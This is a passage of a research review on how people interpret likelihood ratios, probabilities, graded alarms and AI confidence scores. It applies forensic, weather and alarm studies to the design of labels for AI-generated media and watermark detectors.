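| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
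| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Far more probable |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Exceedingly more probable |

On this scale, a missing credential provides no support for fabrication if only 5% of genuine photographs carry one.

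Under the guideline, examiners choose a number first and then look up the phrase. Morrison and colleagues argue that the phrases about support are not really likelihood ratios, because they leave out how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The phrases in the right-hand column include this, but none of the 17 papers in their review tested them.

An earlier review by Eldridge, quoted by Morrison and colleagues, reported that lay people put the phrases used to grade forensic evidence in roughly the intended order but differ widely over what each one means. Numbers can confuse people too. In a 2018 study, Thompson and others showed people two statements and asked which was stronger. Among those comparing random match probabilities, 18% chose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 million, although a match to the rarer profile is stronger evidence.

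### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose the culprit's DNA yields a partial profile that matches one person in 100, and it matches the defendant. The likelihood ratio is 100. If 10,000 people could have committed the crime and no other evidence singles out any of them, about 100 innocent people share the profile with the culprit. The probability that the defendant left the DNA is therefore about 1%.

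The prosecutor's fallacy is to reason that because only 1% of innocent people would match, there is a 99% chance that the defendant is guilty. This confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. It treats the likelihood ratio of 100 as posterior odds of 100 to 1. A reader who takes a detector's 1% false positive rate to mean that a flag is 99% certain to be correct makes the same mistake. The fallacy gives the right answer only when the prior odds are even, and this coincidence complicates several of the experiments.

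In the opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, a juror dismisses the match as worthless because 100 other people would match too. But the match raises the probability from 0.01% to 1%, and together with other evidence it could be decisive.

### Three formats in one trial

Thompson and Newman recruited 541 jury-eligible Americans online and gave them a written account of a sexual assault. The defendant had a seemingly credible alibi, and the victim could not identify the attacker. Participants first learned that a forensic test, of either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the floor, was inconclusive. At that point 3.6% voted guilty.

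Participants then had to suppose that the test had linked the defendant to the scene. For the weaker evidence, the expert gave a random match probability of 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of 100 or the phrase "moderate support". For the stronger evidence, the expert gave a probability of 1 in a million, a ratio of 1 million or the phrase "very strong support".

The conviction rate rose to 24.1% with DNA but only 9.9% with a shoeprint, although the expert used the same figures for both. When the expert gave random match probabilities, the odds of a guilty verdict were about four times as high for the stronger evidence as for the weaker. When the expert used ratios or phrases, the strength of the evidence had no detectable effect on verdicts, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

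Some participants also stated the odds of guilt before and after the expert's testimony, which reveals their effective likelihood ratio, the weight they actually gave the evidence. For DNA, it averaged 5.5 with the weaker evidence and 13.2 with the stronger, with no reliable difference between formats. For shoeprints, only the random match probability produced a reliable increase:

| How the expert reported the shoeprint | Average weight, weaker evidence | Average weight, stronger evidence |
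|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Verbal phrase | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The researchers capped extreme answers before averaging, and the apparent drops in the lower two rows could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a frequency made shoeprint comparison seem more scientific because it implied that the expert had data on how many shoes would leave such a print. A bare ratio may have sounded like a conclusion without evidence. Watermark tools can also report a frequency, for example that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score this high.

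The advantage of frequencies disappeared, however, when other participants answered on a 17-step scale from "impossible" to "certain", on which most steps changed the odds about tenfold. In every format, these participants moved up about two steps for the stronger evidence and one for the weaker, as if the ratios were 100 and 10 instead of 1 million and 100. The effect of format therefore depended on how participants gave their answers, which an experiment with only one response method would have missed.

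Some discounting was reasonable. In a written cross-examination, the expert admitted that the stated figure ignored laboratory error and planted evidence. Thompson and Newman asked participants how probable they considered each route to a false match, and calculated the likelihood ratio that their answers implied:

LR = 1 / [f + r(1 − f) + e(1 − r)(1 − f)]

If the probability of a coincidental match is one in a million, but the probabilities of a false laboratory report and a frame-up are each one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is only about 500. On the 17-step scale, participants who saw DNA evidence moved about as far as their own answers implied. Those who saw shoeprint evidence gave it about a thirtieth of the implied weight. Their error estimates alone therefore can't explain why they gave it so little weight, which Thompson and Newman attribute to the low credibility of shoeprints as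 a kind of evidence.

Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, yet 64% accepted at least one of two statements that confused the strength of the match with the probability that the defendant was its source. The share was 86% among those given a likelihood ratio, 78% among those given a random match probability and 26% among those given a phrase. Nearly half of participants accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. Among those who made only the source-probability error, 32% convicted, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy. Participants judged the statements after giving their verdicts, so some may have favoured the interpretation that fitted their verdict.

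### Weak support mistaken for evidence of innocence

Words may cause fewer errors of that kind, but they can produce a weak-evidence effect, in which people treat weak support for guilt as support for innocence. Kristy Martire, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and colleagues demonstrated this in 2013 with shoeprint evidence. Their expert reported a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000, or used a corresponding phrase. A ratio of 4.5 correctly made participants think guilt more likely, but the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited support", made them think it less likely. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, numbers and phrases changed beliefs equally at the two higher strengths.

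A second experiment in the same paper found no such reversal when the expert offered weak support for the defence. The reversal may occur because calling support "weak" is usually a criticism in ordinary speech. Jurors may also assume that a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it.

In 2014, Martire and colleagues tested ways to prevent the effect. It appeared in 64% of participants who read only the phrase, 32% of those who also saw the full verbal scale with its numerical ranges, 38% of those who saw the strength marked on an unnumbered line, and 13% of those who saw only a numerical ratio. A few of these reversals may reflect careless answers, since 9.9% of participants in Thompson and Newman's experiment lowered their estimate of guilt after "moderate" evidence, and 3.7% did so even after "very strong" evidence.

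If viewers read media labels in the same way, "weak evidence of AI generation" could make them less suspicious than no label. The weak watermark hit in the earlier two-grade example should multiply the odds by about 22, so viewers would be wrong to find it reassuring. Martire's results support showing a number or the whole scale beside such a phrase.

### Whether readers notice the size of a ratio

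Martire's participants gave a ratio of 495,000 no more weight than one of 450. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar plateau when they tested five ratios. On average, participants' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left a fingerprint were about the same for ratios of 5 and 55. Estimates were higher for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same across those three. An earlier study by Ribeiro and others found no difference between ratios of 5,500 and 5.5 million.

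Morrison and colleagues suggest that people sort ratios into low and high, with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, readers turn a graded result back into a binary one, using a threshold that the toolmaker didn't choose and doesn't know. They would give the same weight to watermark hits with ratios of 22 and 90, and more weight to a hit with a ratio of 700.

This is still a hypothesis pieced together from separate studies, and the response scale explains part of the pattern. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 99.8% after a likelihood ratio of 550 and to almost exactly 100% after one of 550,000, a difference too small to show up on a scale from 0 to 100. But ratios of 5 and 55 should move the same person to 83% and 98%, a difference that a sensitive reader would register.

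*Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, 2018) compared how mock jurors responded to categorical and graded match results. Participants gave similar estimates of the likelihood that the defendant had left the prints and committed the crime whether they heard a categorical match or a strong probabilistic one. Weaker probabilistic evidence lowered those estimates, so grading conveyed that a match was weak, which a categorical result could not do. Participants did not otherwise distinguish between different match probabilities.

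### Error rates compared with likelihood ratios

An expert can also tell jurors how often examiners make mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues compared this with giving likelihood ratios in an experiment with 738 people, nearly all living in England, who read about a murder and a fingerprint on a windowsill. In half the conditions, participants received one of the five likelihood ratios. In the others, the expert declared a match, and participants read how examiners had performed on 100 pairs of prints from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. Depending on the condition, the examiners' overall accuracy was 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99%.

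Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the print belonged to the defendant. Their ratings rose with the strength of the evidence in both formats, but nearly four times as steeply for accuracy figures as for likelihood ratios. Their ratings of the likelihood of guilt varied with accuracy but not with the size of the likelihood ratio.

The paper's title describes the judgments based on accuracy figures as "better calibrated", which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Accuracy of 50% is chance and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, while 99% corresponds to 99. The numerical ratios ran from 5 to 550,000. For someone who starts at even odds, the ideal answers range from 50% to 99% with the accuracy figures but only from 83% to nearly 100% with the ratios, so good reasoning would produce a steeper trend for the accuracy figures. For someone who starts at 1%,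 the ratios should produce the wider range, from about 5% to nearly 100%, compared with 1% to 50% for the accuracy figures. The experiment did not ask participants for their starting estimates. Ribeiro and colleagues note that their strength levels are not equivalent across formats.

In their second experiment, with 499 people, some participants saw only a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million, and others saw an accuracy figure of 63% or 99%, with or without that ratio. Participants who saw only the ratio rated the likelihood that the print was the defendant's at 84 out of 100 on average. Adding the 63% accuracy figure lowered the average to 66, close to the 63 among people who saw only that accuracy figure. The lower rating was sensible, because an examiner who is wrong that often cannot provide evidence millions of times stronger than chance. But the average of 63 among people who saw only the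 63% figure suggests that many may have simply repeated the number, which is correct only at even prior odds.

Koehler and colleagues found the opposite in 1995. A laboratory error rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50 had no effect on verdicts in their study. Their participants read a single sentence about errors, whereas Ribeiro's learned how a test had measured the errors. A provenance tool that prints "1% false positive rate" is like the 1995 study in that it doesn't explain how the rate was measured. It might have more influence if it showed how many genuine items the developers tested and how many the tool wrongly flagged.

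Morrison and colleagues object to pairing an error rate with a likelihood ratio when the underlying measurements are continuous. An error rate describes yes-or-no decisions at a particular threshold, while a likelihood ratio involves no such decision. They want experts to validate the system that produces the ratios and show that its results support the value stated in court.

Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested error rates and likelihood ratios together in a written trial about a convenience store robbery. The 897 participants read about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, from an expert who gave either a categorical identification or a likelihood ratio. Half received generic jury instructions and half instructions that included error rates. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high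 for fingerprints as for voices. Including error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds for fingerprints, which were familiar and already trusted, but had no such effect for voices.

The form of the testimony also mattered. According to a summary of the study by CSAFE (2020), a US forensic statistics centre, hearing about error rates did not reduce guilty verdicts when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. Participants may have already taken the ratio as a sign of uncertainty, or they may have been unable to combine it with an error rate. Participants who thought convicting an innocent person was the worst possible mistake were also less likely to vote guilty, as the error-cost rule predicts.

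An instruction can reduce guilty votes without improving jurors' decisions. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute trial with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification. The odds of conviction were about 2.5 times as high under standard instructions as under New Jersey's instruction on the frailty of memory. But the New Jersey instruction did not help jurors tell strong identifications from weak ones. The robbery experiment did not vary the quality of the forensic comparisons, so it cannot show whether error rates improved jurors' judgment or only lowered their trust.

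### Whether explanation helps

Most experiments gave participants a likelihood ratio without explaining what one was. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested whether an explanation helped. Participants watched video testimony in which an expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice recording. For some participants, the expert also explained what the ratio meant and how to apply it. All participants stated their odds before and after the testimony.

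The explanation made little difference. The researchers excluded people with even prior odds, for whom the prosecutor's fallacy would have looked like correct reasoning. Among the rest, 31 of the 232 people who heard the explanation (13%) gave answers consistent with the fallacy, as did 47 of the 272 who did not hear it (17%). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Seven people who heard the explanation and two who did not updated their odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

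The explanation may have taught the error it was supposed to prevent, because its first worked example started from even prior odds, where the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. The example also used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case. Thompson and colleagues suggest working through the actual ratio and avoiding even odds, and provenance tools that explain their scores could do the same.

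Measured rates of the fallacy depend heavily on how researchers test for it. In a 2002 experiment, Nance and Morris inferred it from people's own estimates and found rates of 8% with a likelihood ratio and 2% with a random match probability. In a 2021 study, Bali and colleagues instead asked people whether a fallacious written statement was correct. The share who failed to reject it was 93% after a likelihood ratio, 74% after a random match probability and 84% after a phrase. The 84% is far above the 26% that Thompson and Newman found for phrases. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people in such tasks approve a statement because it sounds like the testimony, without noticing the difference.

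### Why the 2025 review found no best format

Morrison and colleagues' November 2025 review of 17 papers mainly assessed whether people gave more weight to stronger evidence, updated as Bayes' rule requires, and avoided logical errors. People usually gave stronger evidence more weight in every format, although they may only have distinguished low ratios from high ones. In nearly every study, they failed to update as Bayes' rule requires. A stated ratio of 1 million often had a median effective ratio below 10. When Bali and colleagues gave people a ratio of 100, a match probability of 1 in 100 or a corresponding phrase, the median effective ratio was below 10 in each case. As for logical errors, numbers were better than phrases at preventing the weak-evidence effect. Phrases seemed to prevent the prosecutor's fallacy, though the design of the tasks may have produced that advantage.

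The review concludes that these results don't identify a best format, partly because of how the experiments collected answers. Someone limited to whole percentages between 1 and 99 cannot express an effective ratio above 9,801, even if they understand a ratio of 1 million. Some studies took prior odds from one group and posterior odds from another. Seven papers asked about guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned only who left the trace. A juror who accepts that the defendant left a fingerprint may reasonably doubt that the defendant committed the crime, but the analysis would count that doubt as a failure to understand the ratio.

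A participant who fully understands a ratio may still choose not to accept it. In the study by Thompson and colleagues, people with a higher opinion of the expert and the methods gave the evidence more weight. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend asking participants both what they believe and what their odds would be if they applied the stated ratio in full. They also advise using the same people throughout, prior odds well away from even, and several ratios on each side of the suspected boundary. All five reviewers wrote studies that the review covers, so much of this criticism applies to their own work.

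The review assumes that likelihood ratios are the logically correct way to evaluate forensic evidence and examines how best to present them. It therefore does not settle whether jurors decide better with a ratio than with a binary "match". Earlier reviews that also covered categorical testimony did not give a clear answer on whether ratios are harder to understand.

### From written trials to provenance signals

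Real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case with one another, but participants in all 17 papers answered alone, and all but two of the papers presented the testimony only in writing. Discussion might expose the prosecutor's fallacy, or one confident juror might spread it. We can learn more from these experiments about a moderator or judge working alone than about a jury.

Opposing lawyers and experts may also change how people respond. Thompson and Newman included only a short written cross-examination. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* describes an experiment in which cross-examination designed to expose weaknesses had no effect, whichever type of conclusion the examiner gave. A defence expert may be more effective. CSAFE's *Mt. Everest* reports, as the headline finding of a 2021 study by Mitchell and Garrett, that such a witness can neutralise prosecution fingerprint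 evidence. A provenance score on a website normally comes with neither cross-examination nor an opposing expert.

People also have expectations about DNA and fingerprints that they may not have about watermarks. They will give even a very strong result from an unfamiliar watermark little weight if they treat it as they treated shoeprints and voice comparisons, but they may give it too much if they regard it as an infallible computer test. The results for DNA and shoeprints in Thompson and Newman's experiment differed so much that neither can be assumed to apply to watermarks.

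Forensic experiments nearly always present evidence that incriminates someone. Only one experiment in the review, by Martire and colleagues, clearly included ratios that favoured the defence. But provenance tools often find no watermark or credential, and that result may justify only a small change in belief. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether people can limit their response in this way.

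## Experiments on probabilistic warnings and machine confidence scores

American weather forecasters have given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, and engineers have tested graded alarms since the 1980s. Researchers in both fields have compared graded information with ungraded information, such as a single predicted temperature or one red light. Many of their experiments record both what people believe and what they do. This section treats understanding, trust and decision quality separately because a format can improve one without changing the others.

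### What "30%" refers to

To a meteorologist, a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that when conditions are like today's, at least some rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities to choose between that reading and two others. The alternatives were that it would rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading. Only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did, and the most common answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few people gave other interpretations, such as that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain.

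Long exposure to percentage forecasts of rain had taught people little. The Dutch had seen them since 1975 and Greek mass media did not use them, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens rejected the correct reading. Across individuals, the correlation between choosing the correct reading and the share of life spent with such forecasts was only 0.2. Finding out each day whether it rained doesn't tell people what the percentage is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasters for leaving out the reference class, the set of events to which a percentage refers.

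The confusion barely affected a simple decision. On average, people who understood the forecast correctly said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. People can make this decision without knowing the definition if they know that a higher number means more reason to carry an umbrella. The definition matters more when someone has to combine the number with other evidence, as a fact-checker does.

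A "30% AI" label on a photograph is open to similar misreadings, since it could mean that 30% of the picture is AI-generated, that 30% of similar pictures are, or that 30% of detectors flagged it. Stating the reference class would help, for example "about 30 in 100 images with this score contain AI-generated material". Even a clear percentage may be lost before it reaches the public. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists there converted percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain".

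### Phrases and the numbers behind them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses set phrases for ranges of probability. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of these phrases with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%.

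Those readers had the IPCC's conversion table, so a legend was not enough. A second group saw the range next to the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the share of answers that agreed with the IPCC's definitions rose from 27% to 40%, so most still fell outside the stated range. Fordham University adds that the rate doubled for the most extreme phrases. This is a clear gain in understanding, although some people may have just copied the number in front of them.

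The IPCC could also change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Budescu and colleagues derived new cut-offs from the way Americans use the phrases, then applied them to answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of that improvement comes from a wider range for "very likely", which captures more answers even if nobody understands the phrase any better. Developers of provenance tools could still use the method by asking users what "probably AI-generated" means to them before deciding which scores should get that label.

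Two phrases for the same probability can also leave different impressions of the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative wording such as "unlikely" with positive wording such as "a small probability". Participants thought the negative wording reflected less agreement among scientists and weaker evidence. If the result extends to provenance labels, "unlikely to be AI-generated" would make the underlying test seem less sound than "a small chance of being AI-generated".

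### Trust in a figure and in its source

Organisations often hesitate to admit uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as a fall of 116,000 in British unemployment. Others also saw a range, from 17,000 to 215,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The next table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, relative to the plain figure. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

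| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and barely reduced trust in its source, while the sentence reduced both more. But the sentence also gave less information. A reader told only that a number could be wrong may imagine a larger error than the range would have shown, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers.

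Readers noticed that a figure was uncertain but not how uncertain it was. Halving or doubling the range did not detectably change how uncertain the figure seemed, and neither did replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". Mock jurors likewise gave similar weight to likelihood ratios of very different sizes. The word "estimated" alone conveyed no uncertainty.

The numerical result also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, BBC News showed readers of its website different versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians.

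One of the online experiments used figures on migration, a contested subject in Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but an admission of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. That is mildly encouraging for provenance tools that report on political material. However, an official statistic with a margin of error is still roughly right, whereas a 20% chance that a video is fake means the whole event may never have happened.

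### Decisions with and without a probability

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a game about icy roads to study decisions. In the first experiment in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 284 students managed a town's road maintenance for 120 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing or below, and nothing otherwise. Students earned real money for protecting their budgets and saw the actual temperature after each decision.

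The error-cost rule gives the best policy. Unnecessary salting wastes $1,000, and a missed freeze costs $5,000 more than salting would have. A manager should therefore salt when the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000), or about 17%. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather did not affect the scores, and compared the average with the best policy's. The next table covers the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts.

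| Information shown each night | Expected cost above the best policy, per night | Trust in forecasts, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage chance of freezing | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and number of freezes in "100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

Showing students a probability reduced the avoidable cost by about a third and raised trust. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well. The advice to salt or not to salt, which resembles a binary verdict, matched the best policy exactly. Following it every night would have eliminated the avoidable cost, but students mostly ignored it. In a second experiment with 164 students, explaining the calculation behind the advice improved neither trust nor the average expected cost.

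The probability did not always help. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Those who said they used a probability cut-off gave an average of about 27% to 31%. Only two of the 155 students who saw probabilities described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. A reviewer who wants to avoid misses might likewise dismiss the weak watermark hit in the earlier two-grade example because 18% seems too low to matter.

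Students who began with the less accurate forecasts showed no detectable benefit from probabilities, even after the forecasts improved, and their trust remained lower. Similarly, if a provenance tool performs badly at launch, its early users might not benefit from a graded display even after the tool improves.

The participants in these experiments were university students. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical probabilities also help people without higher education, and that the presentation has to suit the decision and the way people process information.

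### Advice that is often wrong

People may stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggest in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that it could be one important reason people ignore weather warnings. Forecasters can try to prevent it by issuing fewer warnings or by attaching a probability to each one.

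LeClerc compared these remedies in a version of the game with 354 students and a penalty of $5,000, which made 20% the best threshold. A computerised aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At the lowest threshold, 68% of its recommendations turned out to be unnecessary, compared with 53% at the highest. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

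Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no detectable effect on decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the advice based on the 20% threshold reduced the avoidable cost from $130 a night to $71, and students followed the advice more often. Advice with a probability is similar to a machine's verdict with a confidence score. The aid's error rate is also realistic for provenance checks, where most flags can be wrong if the base rate is low.

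The evidence that probabilities soften the loss of trust after false alarms is weaker. In the groups with the most false alarms, average trust was 2.3 out of 6 without a probability and 2.4 with one. In the groups with the fewest, it was 2.6 without and 2.9 with. Probabilities raised trust overall, but the gain did not grow as false alarms became more common.

The first experiment had a similar result for inaccurate forecasts. When LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, trust fell by about the same amount whether or not students saw a probability. Avoidable costs rose from roughly $90 to $340 a night for students who saw a probability, and from $130 to $490 for the others. The increase was smaller in dollars for those who saw a probability, but costs nearly quadrupled in both groups.

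### Graded alarms

Operators of aircraft, hospital equipment and industrial plants often must respond to alarms while doing something else. Content moderators working through a queue of flagged items are in a similar position. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this in four laboratory experiments with 256 people. They varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%.

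When half or fewer of the alarms were correct and participants could not check them, most people ignored many of them. Some ignored nearly all, while others used probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they believed were correct. Matching is a poor strategy. If 80% of alarms are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who responds to every alarm is right 80% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 80% is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

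Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they had access to the underlying data, even when checking it took more effort. The benefit was smaller when their workload was heavier. This supports letting moderators who use a provenance tool open the manifest or see which region of an image triggered a flag, as long as they have time to look.

In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the likelihood alarm display, which uses separate signals for alerts that are more and less likely to be correct. Their own test had only four participants and found a benefit only under a heavy workload. Later experiments were larger, though still small. In one, 60 people monitored quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic to order supplies. Those with separate "alarm" and "warning" lights trusted the system more and did better at both tasks than those with a single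 alarm light.

Another experiment with the same simulated plant tested whether more grades were better. Sixty students, in four groups, used systems that were equally good at telling faulty products from sound ones and differed only in where the designers had placed the thresholds:

| System | Signals, with the share of each that were correct |
|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | Alarm 43% |
| Three-stage | Alarm 88%, warning 29% |
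| Four-stage | Alarm 88%, stronger warning 50%, weaker warning 18% |
| Binary, high threshold | Alarm 69% |

Students with the four-stage system separated faulty from sound products better than those with the low-threshold binary alarm. The three-stage system brought no reliable improvement. Students with the high-threshold binary alarm did best, and they also missed the fewest faulty products. By design, this alarm missed more faults than the other systems did, but students followed it consistently, which more than made up for those misses.

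Users of the four-stage system could have matched the high-threshold alarm exactly by acting on the top two signals and ignoring the weaker warning. Ten of the 14 students in the four-stage group moved in that direction by ignoring most weaker warnings. The remaining gap shows how much worse people did with the extra grades when they had only six seconds for each decision.

This result is the most direct evidence so far for a strict binary verdict, but the experiment's design favoured that format because every wrong decision carried the same penalty. One well-placed threshold could therefore suit everybody. The experiment did not test users with different stakes, such as a newsroom and a casual viewer.

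### Confidence scores beside AI advice

A confidence score could help people follow an AI system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants used census data and a model's advice to predict whether a person's income was above a certain level, a task at which people and the model were about equally accurate. Showing the model's confidence made participants rely on it more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

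People can rely on a model more appropriately without becoming more accurate. Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two answers with 60% confidence. A person who always overrules it in such cases will be right 40% of the time. Overruling helps only if the person can tell which of the model's answers are wrong, and a low score doesn't show which ones are. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy conclude that the benefit may depend on whether people have information that the model lacks. In the road-salting game, by contrast, the probability contained the information students needed to decide, so it could improve their choices directly.

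A low score from a provenance tool is therefore most useful to someone who can investigate further. A journalist can ask the photographer for the original file or compare the scene with other footage. A viewer who has only the picture may rightly doubt it but be no better at judging whether it is genuine.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence. The effect could persist after the AI stopped giving advice, but it was weaker when participants learned immediately whether each decision was correct. An overconfident detector could therefore make its users overconfident too, especially if they seldom discover their mistakes.

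### How photographs differ from forecasts

Nearly all the experiments that found better decisions gave participants feedback. LeClerc's students saw the actual temperature after every choice. The students with graded alarms first made 100 practice decisions, hearing a sound after each error, and then saw how often each signal had been right. A person who uses a tool to check a photograph may never find out whether the tool was right. Without feedback, users can't learn from experience how reliable a score of 70% is or notice that a tool's scores are too high. Published test results for each score band could partly replace that experience, as the summary of correct and incorrect signals did for the students.

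The probabilities in the experiments were also accurate by design, because LeClerc generated each night's temperature from the stated forecast. Provenance scores can become less accurate when the content differs from the test data. Forgers may also work to lower the score of a fake, whereas the weather doesn't change in response to a forecast. A graded display that helps people interpret accurate scores could therefore make a successful forgery more persuasive, because a low probability of AI origin would look like a measured result.

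The events in these experiments were much more common than fabrication may be in many settings. Forecasts in the first road-salting experiment gave average freezing probabilities of 25% and 36%, and 30% of the products in the four-system alarm test were faulty. If only 1% of photographs are fabricated, users will see few true positives, and the experiments offer little evidence on how users would treat the graded results they see between them.

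People may also want a provenance result to come out a particular way. A politician's supporter may want a damaging recording to be fake, whereas students in the salting game gained nothing by believing that the roads would freeze. FERN reports that, according to an IPCC study author, readers let their opinions influence how they interpret probability phrases. The migration experiment found no such distortion in reactions to a margin of error, but its readers did not have to accept or reject the figure, whereas a viewer given a probability of fabrication is left to decide whether to believe the recording.

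## Experiments on labels and credentials attached to images, video and text

People form an impression of whether a photograph or recording looks genuine before they consult any tool. A provenance signal helps only if it improves on that impression, so its value depends partly on how well people judge unaided.

### Judgments without a signal

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. The direction of their errors depended on the medium:

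| Medium | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |

In court, people who misjudge whether a recording is real may believe a fake audio confession or discard genuine video of a crime. Participants with legal training did no better than the others. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done.

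Twenty-eight items is only seven per medium on average, so a few convincing fakes or odd-looking genuine clips could push a medium's score below 50%. Other studies also find people near chance on images and text. *As Good as a Coin Toss* puts detection of synthetic media at about 50%, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found people only slightly above chance on portraits. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people judged news articles and could not reliably tell machine-written text from human writing.

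Results for video are less consistent. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults each judged whether four short videos were real, with 76% accuracy. The videos featured public figures, so participants could consider whether the person would say such a thing. They were right about 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but felt equally confident about both. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged videos from two research collections with 63% and 60% accuracy, and overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

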